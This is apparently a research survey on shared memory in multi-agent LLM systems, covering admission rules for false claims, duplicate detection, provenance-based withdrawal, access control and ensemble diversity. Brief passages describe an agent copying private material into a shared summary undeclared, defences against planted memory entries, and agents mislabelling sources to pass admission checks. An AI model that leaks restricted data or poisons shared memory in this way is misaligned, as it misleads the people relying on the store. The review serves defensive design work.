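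Simple statistical models trained on CPB's static claims chose the right action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule and 41% to 48% for the language models. The statistical models learned from 600 cases labelled by the same standard used to score them, so they may do worse under a different standard.

### A running team

GovMem's developers wrote 35 tasks to test whether unsafe entries would affect later judgments, but hadn't run them when they published. CPB's live part measures something similar. Over six rounds, six agents receive short documents, read the claims already in the store, and submit new ones, naming the documents and stored claims that support each new claim. The rule can admit a claim, require more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. All the agents can read an admitted claim from the next round on. At the end, an agent called the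 consumer answers a question using only the store.

Li and colleagues wrote all the documents and decided which ones would be copies before they ran any rule. In one scenario, an agent reads that the Croften county board appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a register document confirms that it was Kyle. Because the county is fictional, no model could recognise the false name from its training. A model judging claims about real places might do better.

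They ran each rule 100 times with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model served as the agents, the consumer and, where the rule needed one, the judge. The table gives the range across the four models. It reports false answers as a share of all runs, and correct answers as a share of the runs whose scenario contained a true answer.

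| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Merge copies, require two sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Require an official source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

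The source-type rule, which admits recent claims from official documents if nothing contradicts them, had by far the best combination of few false answers and many correct ones. It led to 90% correct answers in two kinds of scenario but none in a third, where no suitable official document supported the answer. A team using this rule could not share the result of a test it had run itself unless the operator treated the test as an official source.

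A rule that merged copies and required two sources kept out most false claims, but it also refused at least 87% of true ones. With every model, it admitted a smaller share of true claims than of false ones. In some scenarios, two agents each received independent evidence for the same true claim, but the rule admitted nothing, probably because it counts only the sources that a candidate cites and neither agent had seen the other's document. An operator using such a rule would have to combine the agents' evidence before counting sources.

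The rule that CPB calls a majority vote admits a claim with only one supporting source, as long as nothing visible contradicts it. With Llama, the rule refused 89% of false candidates, but the consumer was exposed to a false entry almost as often as under a rule that admitted everything. Llama's agents had restated the same falsehoods many times without citing a source. Refusing most of these restatements made little difference, because one version that cited a source was enough to put the falsehood in the store.

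Using a language model to decide which claims to admit also worked poorly. Qwen admitted every claim, true or false. Claude was much stricter, but it admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones, so it reduced errors mainly by admitting fewer claims overall. The store allowed entries to be withdrawn, but none of the rules withdrew any, and all 1,695 false entries admitted across the tests went uncorrected.

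### Removing duplicates and checking consistency

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published memory systems. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory layer that compares each new fact with the ten most similar entries. A language model then chooses whether to add the fact, update an entry with it, delete an entry it contradicts, or do nothing.

When Li and colleagues used Mem0 as the shared store and admitted every claim, it merged 86% of Llama's claims and 67% of Gemma's into existing entries. This reduced duplication but barely improved accuracy. A false belief remained in 50% to 62% of runs, compared with 50% to 63% with an ordinary store, and the share of false answers was about the same. Most merges added a false claim to an entry that already contained it.

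In April 2026, Mem0 released a new algorithm that adds facts without updating or deleting old ones, although it still removes duplicates before writing. According to Mem0's *The Token Efficient Memory Algorithm*, facts that an agent generates now get the same weight as facts from users. This fixes a problem with the old version, which often ignored an agent's report that it had booked a flight. But an agent's guess now also gets the same weight as a user's statement.

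*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against attackers who plant entries in an agent's memory. For each question, the system retrieves several related memories, has a model reason from each one separately, and discards memories that lead to unusual reasoning. The paper reports that this reduced the success of attacks by more than 95%. The method assumes that most of the retrieved memories are sound.

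As an admission check in CPB, A-MemGuard compared each candidate with its cited sources and the five most similar entries. It rejected none of the false claims from Qwen or Claude, 1% of Gemma's and 18% of Llama's. The documents cited for the false claims generally supported them, so there was no inconsistency to find. With Claude, it withheld about half of all candidates, including a third of the true ones. A-MemGuard performed poorly as an admission rule, but Wei and colleagues built it to catch a few malicious entries among many good ones when an agent reads them, which was not tested here.

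### When the store is the only source

In the 553 cases where the store held one false belief on the question and no true one, the consumer asserted the false belief 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Li and colleagues had told the consumer that the beliefs were vetted and instructed it to use nothing else and answer in at most ten words. The result therefore measures what happens when an agent relies entirely on memory, not how gullible the models are. An agent that could look up the original document or had room to express doubt might do better.

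A competing true belief helped a great deal. When the store held one false and one true belief, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone. Including answers that gave both values, the false value appeared in 60% of Qwen's answers but only 16% of Claude's, so the choice of model mattered much more once the store contained a disagreement. When the store held three or more false beliefs and one true one, 42% of answers gave only the false value, though there were just 24 such cases.

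These figures are a reason not to refuse too many claims, because a true claim that is kept out of memory cannot make an agent doubt a false one. The evidence for this protective effect comes from a single kind of scenario, in which a later document confirmed the truth.

### Copies in different words

To test how well the rules recognise copies, Li and colleagues gave one agent a false document and a copy of it at the same time. The copy was exact or reworded, and in some runs the reworded copy had the label of an official register. The table shows how often the consumer then gave the false answer across all four models.

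| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Merge copies, require two sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Require an official source | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The merging rule compares wording, so it treated a reworded copy as a separate source. DEPEN, the older method for detecting copying, failed in the same way. So did the simple rule of reviewing every correlated claim, which had done well in the GovMem study. In that study, each candidate had a recorded type of dependence, but in CPB the rule had to detect copies from their text.

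The source-type rule resisted reworded copies only while they were labeled as ordinary web text. It never detected the copying, and it usually admitted a copy once it had an official label. Whoever assigns the labels therefore controls what enters the store. If agents label their own sources, the rule gives little protection against an agent that mislabels one.

Comparing meaning worked better than comparing wording. In a version of the merging rule tested with Qwen and Claude, a model checked whether two texts implied each other and merged them if they did. This reduced false answers to 10% for reworded copies and 15% for those with an official label. Two independent documents that report the same fact could also imply each other, and the rule would then merge them even though each confirms the other. In the test, it still admitted 95% of the claims with independent support, presumably because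 the supporting documents differed in some detail.

### Switching off the agents' access to the store

Agents that read a store may write its claims back as new candidates. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues repeated 60 runs with two of the models. They admitted every claim but prevented the agents from reading the store, which the consumer could still read.

| | Claude, agents read the store | Claude, agents don't | Qwen, agents read the store | Qwen, agents don't |
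|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate claims per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False candidates per run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False claims written, all runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

Reading the store led Claude's agents to submit almost four times as many claims, but hardly any of the additional claims were false. Nearly all the false claims came directly from the documents. This is evidence against a feedback loop in which agents read the store and generate many new false claims, at least over six rounds of short factual statements. False answers were slightly more common when the agents could read the store, but the difference was two or three runs out of 60.

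The test can't show whether repetition helps a false claim enter the store, because the rule admitted every claim the first time an agent submitted it. If a rule instead required three agents to support a claim, agents restating what they had read in a colleague's message could turn one supporter into three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether such agreement increases false admissions under rules that count support.

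The agents also only reported facts. They didn't design software or make plans based on earlier claims, so the test didn't cover cases where a planner bases a decision on an uncertain figure and other agents then treat that decision as settled.

### Perfect knowledge of copying

Finally, Li and colleagues gave the merging rule the true record of which documents were copies, information no real rule would have. With Qwen and Claude, the rule then refused every copied false claim, however the copy was worded or labelled. It also refused every true claim whose only second source was a copy.

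They then gave the rule claims supported by two independent documents. It admitted false claims in 95% of runs and true claims in 90%, but each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the difference is not meaningful. Information about who copied whom showed that the documents were independent, but not whether they were correct.

The 95% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a working store, because Li and colleagues made both documents wrong in every false case. The actual risk depends on how reliable the sources are. If two independent sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability $e$, the probability that both are wrong when they agree is:

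$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + (1-e)^2}$$

This is about 0.3% if each source is wrong 5% of the time, 6% if each is wrong 20% of the time, and 31% if each is wrong 40% of the time. An operator can't tell which of these figures applies from even a complete record of copying. To find out, somebody has to check a sample of the sources' claims directly, for instance by rerunning the PolarDB benchmark.

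## Tracing and withdrawing a wrong entry

Suppose the operator reruns the PolarDB benchmark, confirms the tester's figure of 1,200 queries per second, and deletes the researcher's note that says 2,000. Agents will no longer retrieve that note, but they can still retrieve the planner's conclusion that one server is enough, last week's project summary, and anything else agents wrote after reading the note. The coder may also have the old figure in its context, which changes to the store don't affect.

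Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in existing systems, where deletion changes one index but leaves derived copies untouched. Only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offer any kind of rollback. That count combines restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The last is by far the hardest. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, tests whether agents can still recover information after someone has asked for it to be deleted. It found a consistent tension between forgetting, access control and usefulness.

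### What a provenance graph records

To find everything that came from the researcher's note, the operator needs a record of derivations. A provenance graph records them by showing each entry as a point, with an arrow to every entry that an agent derived from it. *Proactive Provenance Policies for Automatic Cryptographic Data Centric Security* (2021) applies the W3C's PROV model, a general standard, to data security. PROV distinguishes entities, activities and agents. In this case, the note and the conclusion would be entities, the planner's calculation an activity, and the planner an agent.

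Removing entries by author is a poor substitute for tracing them through the graph. If the researcher wrote 50 entries and one is wrong, removing them all loses 49 good ones. It also leaves in place the conclusion the planner based on the wrong entry, because that conclusion is listed under the planner's name.

A citation names a document that supports a claim. If the planner's conclusion cites the vendor's benchmark report, a reader can check the report but can't tell whether the planner read it or only read the researcher's note about it. If the researcher copied the figure wrongly, the report would still be correct, and a search for entries that cite it would return both correct entries and entries that repeat the error. Citations form a provenance graph only if each entry cites every earlier entry that its author used.

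### Withdrawing one entry

Suppose the store contains these five entries.

| Entry | Content | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| A | PolarDB handles 2,000 queries per second | The old report |
| B | One PolarDB server can carry the expected 1,500 queries per second | A |
| C | Project summary: PolarDB's speed is 2,000 queries per second | A |
| D | PolarDB is fast enough for the customer's search page | B and E |
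| E | Another company runs a similar search page on PolarDB | A call with that company |

When the operator withdraws A, the software follows the arrows to B and C. Neither has any other support, so it withdraws them too. D loses B but keeps E, so its support is weaker. If B had a likelihood ratio of 4, E has one of 3, and the two are independent given whether D is true, then starting from even odds, the odds on D fall from 12 to 1 (92%) to 3 to 1 (75%).

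D survives because E supports it without B. If D were instead a monthly cost, calculated from the number of servers in B and the price per server in E, it would fail without B. The arrows are the same in both cases, so the system must also record how D uses its parents, or have an agent work D out again.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that keeps affected entries and marks them. The system ranks each entry by its similarity to the query multiplied by a trust score, which drops if any ancestor is untrusted, private or revoked. D would remain in the store with a lower score, but the penalty for a revoked ancestor is the same however good E is. The system blocks any high-risk action that relies on a marked entry, and it can ask for a fresh check for less risky uses.

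MAP-Graph succeeded on 95% of 2,700 synthetic tasks, but it chose exactly the right response (allow, block, check again or redact) on only 73%. The success rate can include safe interventions that weren't the right ones. Wang and colleagues also reset the graph after each task, so the test provides little evidence about entries that agents have been reusing for months.

### When nobody recorded the link

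Now suppose the planner read A, wrote B in its own words and didn't name A as the source. Withdrawing A removes C but leaves B, which has no recorded parent and so looks like an original observation. D keeps its apparent odds of 12 to 1. Even before the withdrawal, the missing link would lead a system that counts sources to treat B and C as independent.

Software can record links without relying on agents to declare them. When an agent in MAP-Graph writes an entry based on its messages, the system links that entry to every memory the agent had retrieved and every source visible to it. This makes it much harder to miss the link from A to B, but it also creates links to entries the agent didn't use. If the planner retrieved five entries and used only A, B has four false parents, and withdrawing any of them would cast doubt on B. With five parents per entry, an entry can have 25 ancestors two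 steps back and 125 three steps back, so in a small store one withdrawal could soon mark most of the entries as doubtful.

Restoring a backup from before A existed would remove all of A's descendants, even if nobody recorded the links. It would also remove every good entry written since, including the tester's measurement. *MemTxn* (2026) tests this general kind of recovery for storage faults. Its system restored the complete set of active entries after faults that altered several at once, without a record of which ones had changed. Such recovery works when the earlier state was right and something damaged it, but A was wrong when the researcher wrote it.

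### Four failures in a live service

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a commercial memory service, MemClaw, keeps such records and acts on them. This is a company's evaluation of its own product, using test software it also built. The tests used a single customer account and included no other system for comparison. However, the paper reports several unflattering results.

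Agents in the account belong to groups called fleets. The study names four ways shared memory can fail and tests each on the live service.

| Failure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage: an agent reads an entry it has no right to see | 24 agents in four fleets searched for eight secrets | Search returned the secret in 72 of 164 cases where it shouldn't have |
| Stale propagation: agents keep reading an old version after an update | Agents searched for 40 new facts | Members of the writer's fleet found them in 117 of 120 cases |
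| Persisting contradictions: incompatible entries both stay active | Pairs of writes gave different values for the same property | The newer value replaced the older in all 90 cases where the store accepted both |
| Loss of provenance: nobody can tell where an entry came from | 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before | All 50 chains were traceable, with the right authors |

In each fleet, one agent wrote a secret for its fleet and another for itself alone. The test found 72 leaks and four misses. Search would have produced the same counts if it had returned every fleet secret to everybody and every private secret to nobody, because four agents would then have failed to find their own secrets. Margalit and colleagues instead attribute the misses to the similarity ranking. Yet in the test of new facts, agents from other fleets found nothing in 80 searches, and the paper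 doesn't reconcile this with the 72 leaks.

In a second leak, an agent that knew an entry's identifier could fetch the entry directly from another fleet, even when the agent's trust level should have prevented this. The service looked up the agent's identity but did not use it. The company fixed this the next day, and a repeat test found no leaks in 36 attempts.

The contradiction test is the most worrying for anyone trying to correct an entry. The service detected only 98 contradictions across 200 pairs, because a filter for near-duplicates had rejected 206 of the 400 writes before they reached the contradiction detector. "PolarDB handles 1,200 queries per second" is nearly identical to "PolarDB handles 2,000 queries per second", so a filter like this may discard the correction as a copy of the error. Margalit and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from the repetitive wording of their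 test data, which included many exact duplicates. They propose checking for contradictions before filtering out near-duplicates when a write states its subject, property and value separately.

The provenance result of 50 out of 50 is weaker than it sounds. The testing software supplied the identifier of each parent entry, so the test shows that MemClaw preserves links it receives, but not that agents would provide them. The test also traced each chain backwards from the last entry to the first, whereas an operator withdrawing a wrong entry has to trace forwards to find everything derived from it. None of the tests checked whether entries derived from an outdated entry were also marked as outdated.

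### Committing and withdrawing beliefs in MemTX

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a program prepares its changes privately and then commits them or abandons them. In their system, an agent first saves a claim as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. When the agent asks to commit the claim, MemTX makes four checks:

1. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has very high authority.
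2. The claim must still be within its period of validity.
3. The claim must not lose a conflict with another value for the same property. If the rival value arrived after the transaction began, MemTX rejects the new claim. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and MemTX holds the claim for a person to review if the sources rank equally.
4. None of the claim's recorded ancestors may be awaiting withdrawal.

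MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as sending a refund, while relevant claims are still tentative. In the paper's example, a support agent saves the belief that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and the refund can't go out until the agent has committed or abandoned that belief.

If the belief later proves false, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and sets derived summaries aside for an agent to rebuild from the remaining sources. For a reversible action, it logs that compensation is required but doesn't carry it out. It lists a refund that has already gone out as irreversible.

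In the earlier example, withdrawing A would revoke B and set the summary C aside. MemTX would also revoke D, because it deactivates every descendant even when other evidence remains. That is safer than leaving D untouched, but an agent would then have to derive D again from E.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 tasks: 60 contained a trap, and 30 were ordinary tasks that a system could fail by blocking too much. A harder set of 56 tasks combined several faults. The table compares MemTX with the strongest competitor overall, a version of the transaction system Cordon that they had extended to withdraw derived entries. The last column gives the share of 24 refund cases in which Cordon's stored beliefs led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value. MemTX's stored beliefs led to no such actions with any model.

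| Model | 90 tasks: MemTX | 90 tasks: Cordon | 56 tasks: MemTX | 56 tasks: Cordon | Harmful refunds: Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 39.3% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% | 25% |

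Li and colleagues designed the tasks around six kinds of fault that MemTX targets and rebuilt the competing systems themselves, so MemTX was likely to have an advantage. Oddly, MemTX did worst on the 90 tasks with GPT-5.5, the strongest model.

MemTX made every required withdrawal with four models and 96% of them with the fifth, but systems with no repair at all scored 83% on the same measure, and Cordon with withdrawal added did as well as MemTX. Switching off withdrawals in MemTX is a better test of what they contribute, and doing so lowered task success by about eleven percentage points. On some of the longest chains in the harder set, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but the team never rebuilt a correct answer.

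The paper also reports that a program checked 5.5 million possible states of the system and found no case in which the withdrawal procedure missed a descendant. This result covers only recorded links. In one group of harder tasks, an agent copied private material into a shared summary, and every system failed all of these tasks with every model. With GPT-5.5, the agent hadn't declared what it had copied, so MemTX had no link to inspect.

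### Using provenance to control who reads what

An operator can also leave an entry in place and restrict who reads it. In Collaborative Memory, each fragment $m$ carries a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it, $A(m)$, and the resources they used, $R(m)$, such as article databases. An agent $a$ working for user $u$ at time $t$ may read the fragment only if:

$$A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \quad\text{and}\quad R(m) \subseteq R(a,t)$$

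To retrieve a fragment, the user must currently have permission to call every agent that contributed to it, and the agent reading it must have access to every resource those agents used to write it. If a finance agent and a market agent wrote a fragment together from two databases, a user who may call only the market agent can't retrieve it, even if most of it concerns the market.

The system applies the rule at each read, so removing a permission also hides old fragments. Rezazadeh and colleagues tested this with five users and five agents, each of which searched papers from one scientific field. They asked the same 100 questions as they gradually granted permissions and then took them away. Accuracy rose and fell with the permissions, and users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use at the time.

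If a whole database proves unreliable, an operator could close it to all agents, and this rule would then hide every fragment made directly from it. The record is much less useful for a single wrong fragment, because it lists contributors and resources but not the earlier fragments that an agent read.

The same gap can weaken access control. Agents with shared memory often answer without querying a database. If $R(m)$ includes only the resources an agent queried itself, a fragment written entirely from memory has an empty list, and any agent meets the second condition. Li and colleagues similarly object that a belief inferred from a private fragment doesn't inherit the fragment's restrictions. MAP-Graph deals with this by letting an agent read a derived entry only if the agent may read every entry used to derive it. If no agent qualifies, only the agent that wrote the entry can read it.

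### Which version agents see

A correction can also fail because two agents edit the same entry at once. Suppose the researcher opens entry A to add the size of the test machine. Meanwhile, the tester corrects the speed from 2,000 to 1,200. The researcher then saves its version, which still has 2,000, and overwrites the correction. A coder that reads the entry afterwards gets the wrong figure, even though a planner that read it between the two saves got the right one.

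In computer architecture, memory consistency rules define when one processor's writes become visible to the others, and in what order. Yu and colleagues apply the idea to agents and divide it into two problems. The first is when an agent's write becomes visible and how the store orders simultaneous writes. The second is what an agent should do when it reads conflicting or outdated versions. Both are harder than in hardware because agents' entries have undeclared dependencies, and two entries can contradict each other without being versions of the same record. Yu and colleagues point out that nobody has yet formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory.

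MemTX shows each agent the store as it was when that agent's transaction began. In the example, the tester's change arrived after the researcher's transaction began, so MemTX would reject the researcher's save. But in the harder tests, some agents retried in a new transaction that began after the correction. MemTX then no longer treated their old value as late, and it kept the value from the source with more authority. With three of the five models, none of the systems stopped any outdated writes in those tests.

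MemClaw has a mode that makes new entries visible immediately, but the writer has to wait. In a test of eight facts, another agent's first search always found the new entry. A typical write took 1.8 seconds, but under heavy use the slowest 1% took about 19 seconds. *AIM* claims that no existing benchmark evaluates memory when several agents update it simultaneously. That is hard to reconcile with these two studies, since both include simultaneous writers.

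Consistency rules determine which version of an entry agents see, but that version may be false. In MemClaw's test, the newer value always replaced the older one, so a late falsehood would presumably have replaced the truth too. A perfectly consistent store would then give every agent the same false entry at the same time. In a slower store, the planner might read the new, false value while the coder still had the old one, and their disagreement could prompt someone to check. But the same delay would also slow a correction, and an agent could send an order or a refund before the correction arrived.

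## Ways to make agents know different things

If a slow store leaves the planner and the coder with different speeds for PolarDB, their disagreement may prompt a check, but only by luck. An operator can also make agents differ on purpose, but this helps only if the agents make different errors. For example, if a sceptical engineer agent and an optimistic one both retrieve the researcher's note, they will word their reports differently but both give the speed as 2,000 queries per second.

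### What disagreement is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much a group gains from disagreement when each member estimates a number and the group's answer is the average. If $n$ members give estimates $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, and the true value is $y$, then:

$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

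When a group's answer is the average of its members' answers, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. Each member's error is the difference between its answer and the average, plus the difference between the average and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the members' differences from the average sum to zero.

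Suppose the true value is 10 and three agents estimate it as 8, 10 and 15. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. Their mean is 11, and the squared distances of the estimates from the mean are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67. The group's squared error is therefore $9.67 - 8.67 = 1$, which matches the squared error of the mean, $(11 - 10)^2$. If all three had read a false entry and answered 15, the spread would be zero and the group's squared error would be 25.

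Increasing the spread of the agents' answers does not reduce the group's error if the average member's error rises by as much or more. If the agents answer 5, 10 and 18, the spread rises to 28.67, but the average member's error rises to 29.67 and the group's error is still 1. If they answer 8, 10 and 21, the spread is 32.67 and the group's error rises to 9.

An operator can measure the spread without knowing the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' average squared error can never be smaller than the spread, so strong disagreement proves that some members are badly wrong, though close agreement doesn't prove that they are right. The identity covers only averages of numbers. The result of a vote depends instead on how many agents fail on the same question.

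### Separate sources

The most direct way to make agents know different things is to give each one its own database. Each agent then has less material to work with, which can cancel the benefit of knowing different things. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small neural networks on 200 examples of a simple function. When they held back a different 40 examples from each network, the networks disagreed more, but the group's error was about the same as when every network saw all 200. In other set-ups, holding back examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

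Yamamoto, Iida and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration in Multi-Agent Systems for Content Inference*, tried separate databases with language models. Agents received the title of a scientific paper and had to guess its abstract. Each agent could search papers from only one field, such as computer vision or machine learning, and could search again as the conversation developed. The study compared four architectures:

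- Decentralised: every agent talks to every other.
- Centralised: a supervisor decides whom to ask.
- Layered: agents work in stages, and each stage builds on the one before.
- Shared pool: every agent can read everything that any agent has said.

The scores below measure how close in meaning the guesses were to the real abstracts. In the second column, the agents used only databases from fields relevant to the paper.

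| Arrangement | All databases | Relevant databases only |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Decentralised | 0.566 | 0.588 |
| Centralised | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| Layered | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| Shared pool | 0.565 | 0.578 |

All four architectures, including the one called a shared pool, kept the databases separate, so comparing them shows the effect of different conversations, not of different memory. The only agent that could search all the databases worked alone and did worse than every team. But the teams also made more model calls and had a discussion, either of which might explain the difference.

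The gains are also small on this scale, where the background section of one generated abstract scored 0.48 even though the abstract was about a different subject from the real paper. The clearest result is that excluding irrelevant databases helped the single agent and three of the four teams, so an operator who divides up sources should also leave out irrelevant ones.

The benefit of private memory of past work depends just as much on the details. In the coding tests by Wu and colleagues, agents with private stores did slightly better than agents with no memory when the system turned episodes into general procedures every five tasks. With intervals of two, ten or twenty tasks, they did worse than agents with no memory on all three measures, even though their stores were still separate.

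Separate databases may also contain information from the same origin. Suppose one agent reads the vendor's documentation, a second reads user forums and a third runs benchmarks. If the forum posts repeat the vendor's figure, the first two agents are relying on the same source. To get three independent sources, the operator has to choose them by where their information came from. Giving agents separate sources means they repeat searches, and an agent may lack a document it needs.

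### Different reading from one store

Agents can keep a common store and still read different parts of it. A standard method for varying search results is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998. It picks entries one at a time, and each time it takes the entry $d$ with the highest value of:

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)$$

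Here $q$ is the query, $S$ is the set of entries already picked, and $\text{sim}$ is a measure of similarity, such as how close two embeddings are. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises resemblance to anything already picked. With $\lambda = 1$ the method is an ordinary search, and lower values give more variety.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the planner has already picked one of the five notes based on the old PolarDB report. Another of the five has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.95 to the first note, so it scores $0.45 - 0.475 = -0.025$. The tester's note describes its benchmark in different words and has a similarity of 0.8 to the query and 0.6 to the first note. It scores $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$, so the planner reads it next.

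However, the method can hide a correction. If the tester had copied the old note's wording and changed only the figure to 1,200, its note might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.97. It would then score $-0.035$ and rank below the redundant copy. MemClaw's near-duplicate filter carries the same risk.

Maximal marginal relevance diversifies what one agent reads. If four agents send the same query, they all receive the same varied selection, so their overlap is still 1. To make the agents differ from one another, the formula needs a third term that penalises resemblance to what colleagues have read. If $T$ is the set of entries in the colleagues' contexts and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, the score becomes:

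$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s) - \mu\max_{t\in T}\text{sim}(d,t)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.5 and another agent has already read the first note, a second agent would start with the tester's note instead of a copy of the old figure.

Published memory systems for agents don't appear to use such a penalty. The nearest equivalents divide the work, as *Argus* does when it sends each searcher to look for a different piece of missing evidence. With a penalty on reading, the agent that searches first gets the most relevant entries and leaves the rest for the last agent, whose answers may be worse. The operator would also have to exempt entries that every agent needs, such as the requirements.

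The penalty also has to account for shared sources. Otherwise five agents could each read a different one of the five PolarDB notes and still learn only the same measurement.

### Answering before reading

An operator can also delay sharing until each agent has answered. Each agent first works on the question using only its own context and tools, and software records its answer where no other agent can see it. The agent then reads the shared memory or the other agents' answers and may revise its own. The software keeps both answers, so the operator can count the first ones as votes and see which agents changed their answers and what they had read before doing so.

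The best available evidence comes from agents that read one another's answers rather than a shared store. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed an earlier study in which five agents answered a question and then debated it. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a majority vote among the five agents' first answers 74.7%, and the answer after the debate 71.5%. The vote was more accurate than the debate, and it took less computation because it used only the answers given before the debate.

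The same analysis covers eight studies that compared teams of communicating agents with repeated sampling or with a single agent on a matched budget. The communicating teams did worse on average in every study, by 4.2 percentage points overall. Much of the benefit attributed to discussion in other comparisons comes from having several answers instead of one.

When all the agents have the same information, a message from one agent is computed from material the recipient already has, so it cannot add information about the right answer. It can still help by making the recipient work longer on the question, but so can drawing more samples.

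Whether a round of reading helps also depends on how accurate the agents were before it. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents are right, the expected change is:

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

This is negative when $p$ exceeds $a/(a+b)$. If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% gain six points from the first round, while agents that start at 90% lose six. The formula unrealistically assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same however many colleagues are right, but it explains why the same discussion can help a weak team and harm a strong one.

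Recording first answers requires an extra model call for each agent, plus any work that the store would have saved. It is worthwhile only if agents can work out or measure the answer themselves. If an agent is asked how much data the customer has and can't ask the customer, it can only guess. Agents may also stick to their first answers. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models prefer to agree with their own previous outputs. That tendency would help an agent resist a false entry but also make it slower to accept a correction.

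### Teams of different models

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes even when they read different material, so an operator can also mix models. Models from different companies still share many errors, which limits the benefit, and early results on mixing models conflicted.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that arranges different open models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer. The system was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a system's answers to everyday instructions with reference answers. It won 65.1% of comparisons, while GPT-4o, then a leading model, won 57.5%.

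Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the benefit of blending answers came from using different models. They took six answers from the best of six models and had another model blend them into one. The blended answer won 65.7% of comparisons, against 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of all six models and 53.1% for the best model alone. Repeated samples from one strong model therefore varied enough for blending to help, without the weaker models' answers.

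They then tried over 70 mixtures on three tests, covering general knowledge, code and mathematics. Quality and diversity both improved the results, but quality had the larger effect on every test, about 1.4 times as large on general knowledge and 3.2 times as large on code. This fits the identity, which implies that members that add spread by being worse don't necessarily help.

Mixing models did help in some cases. When questions came from all three tests and weren't labeled by test, the best mixture scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for repeated samples of the best all-round model. Another experiment started with a system that combined 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about two points, while adding one about five points weaker lowered it by more than one and a half points.

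How the team combines its answers may matter as much as who is on it. Maryanskyy and colleagues contrast blending with selection, where a judge picks one answer and discards the others. Let $\mu$ be the average quality of the best single model's answers, $M$ the average quality of the mixed team's answers, and $O$ the average quality of the best answer the mixed team produces. If $s$ is the share of the gap between $M$ and $O$ that the judge manages to recover, the mixed team does better when:

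$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

If the best model averages 70, the mixed team averages 60 and the team's best answers average 80, the judge has to close more than half of the gap between 60 and 80 for the team to beat the best model. A judge that picks at random would average 60, so the operator would do better to use the best model alone.

One experiment compared each team's output on 42 tasks with a single answer from Claude Opus. A mixed team had a win rate of 81% when a judge chose among its answers. The same approach with three copies of Opus had a win rate of 51%. When a model blended the mixed team's answers instead, the rate was 18%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of selection, because some of the same judges both chose and scored the answers. With independent judges, the effects kept their direction but shrank by 53% to 67%.

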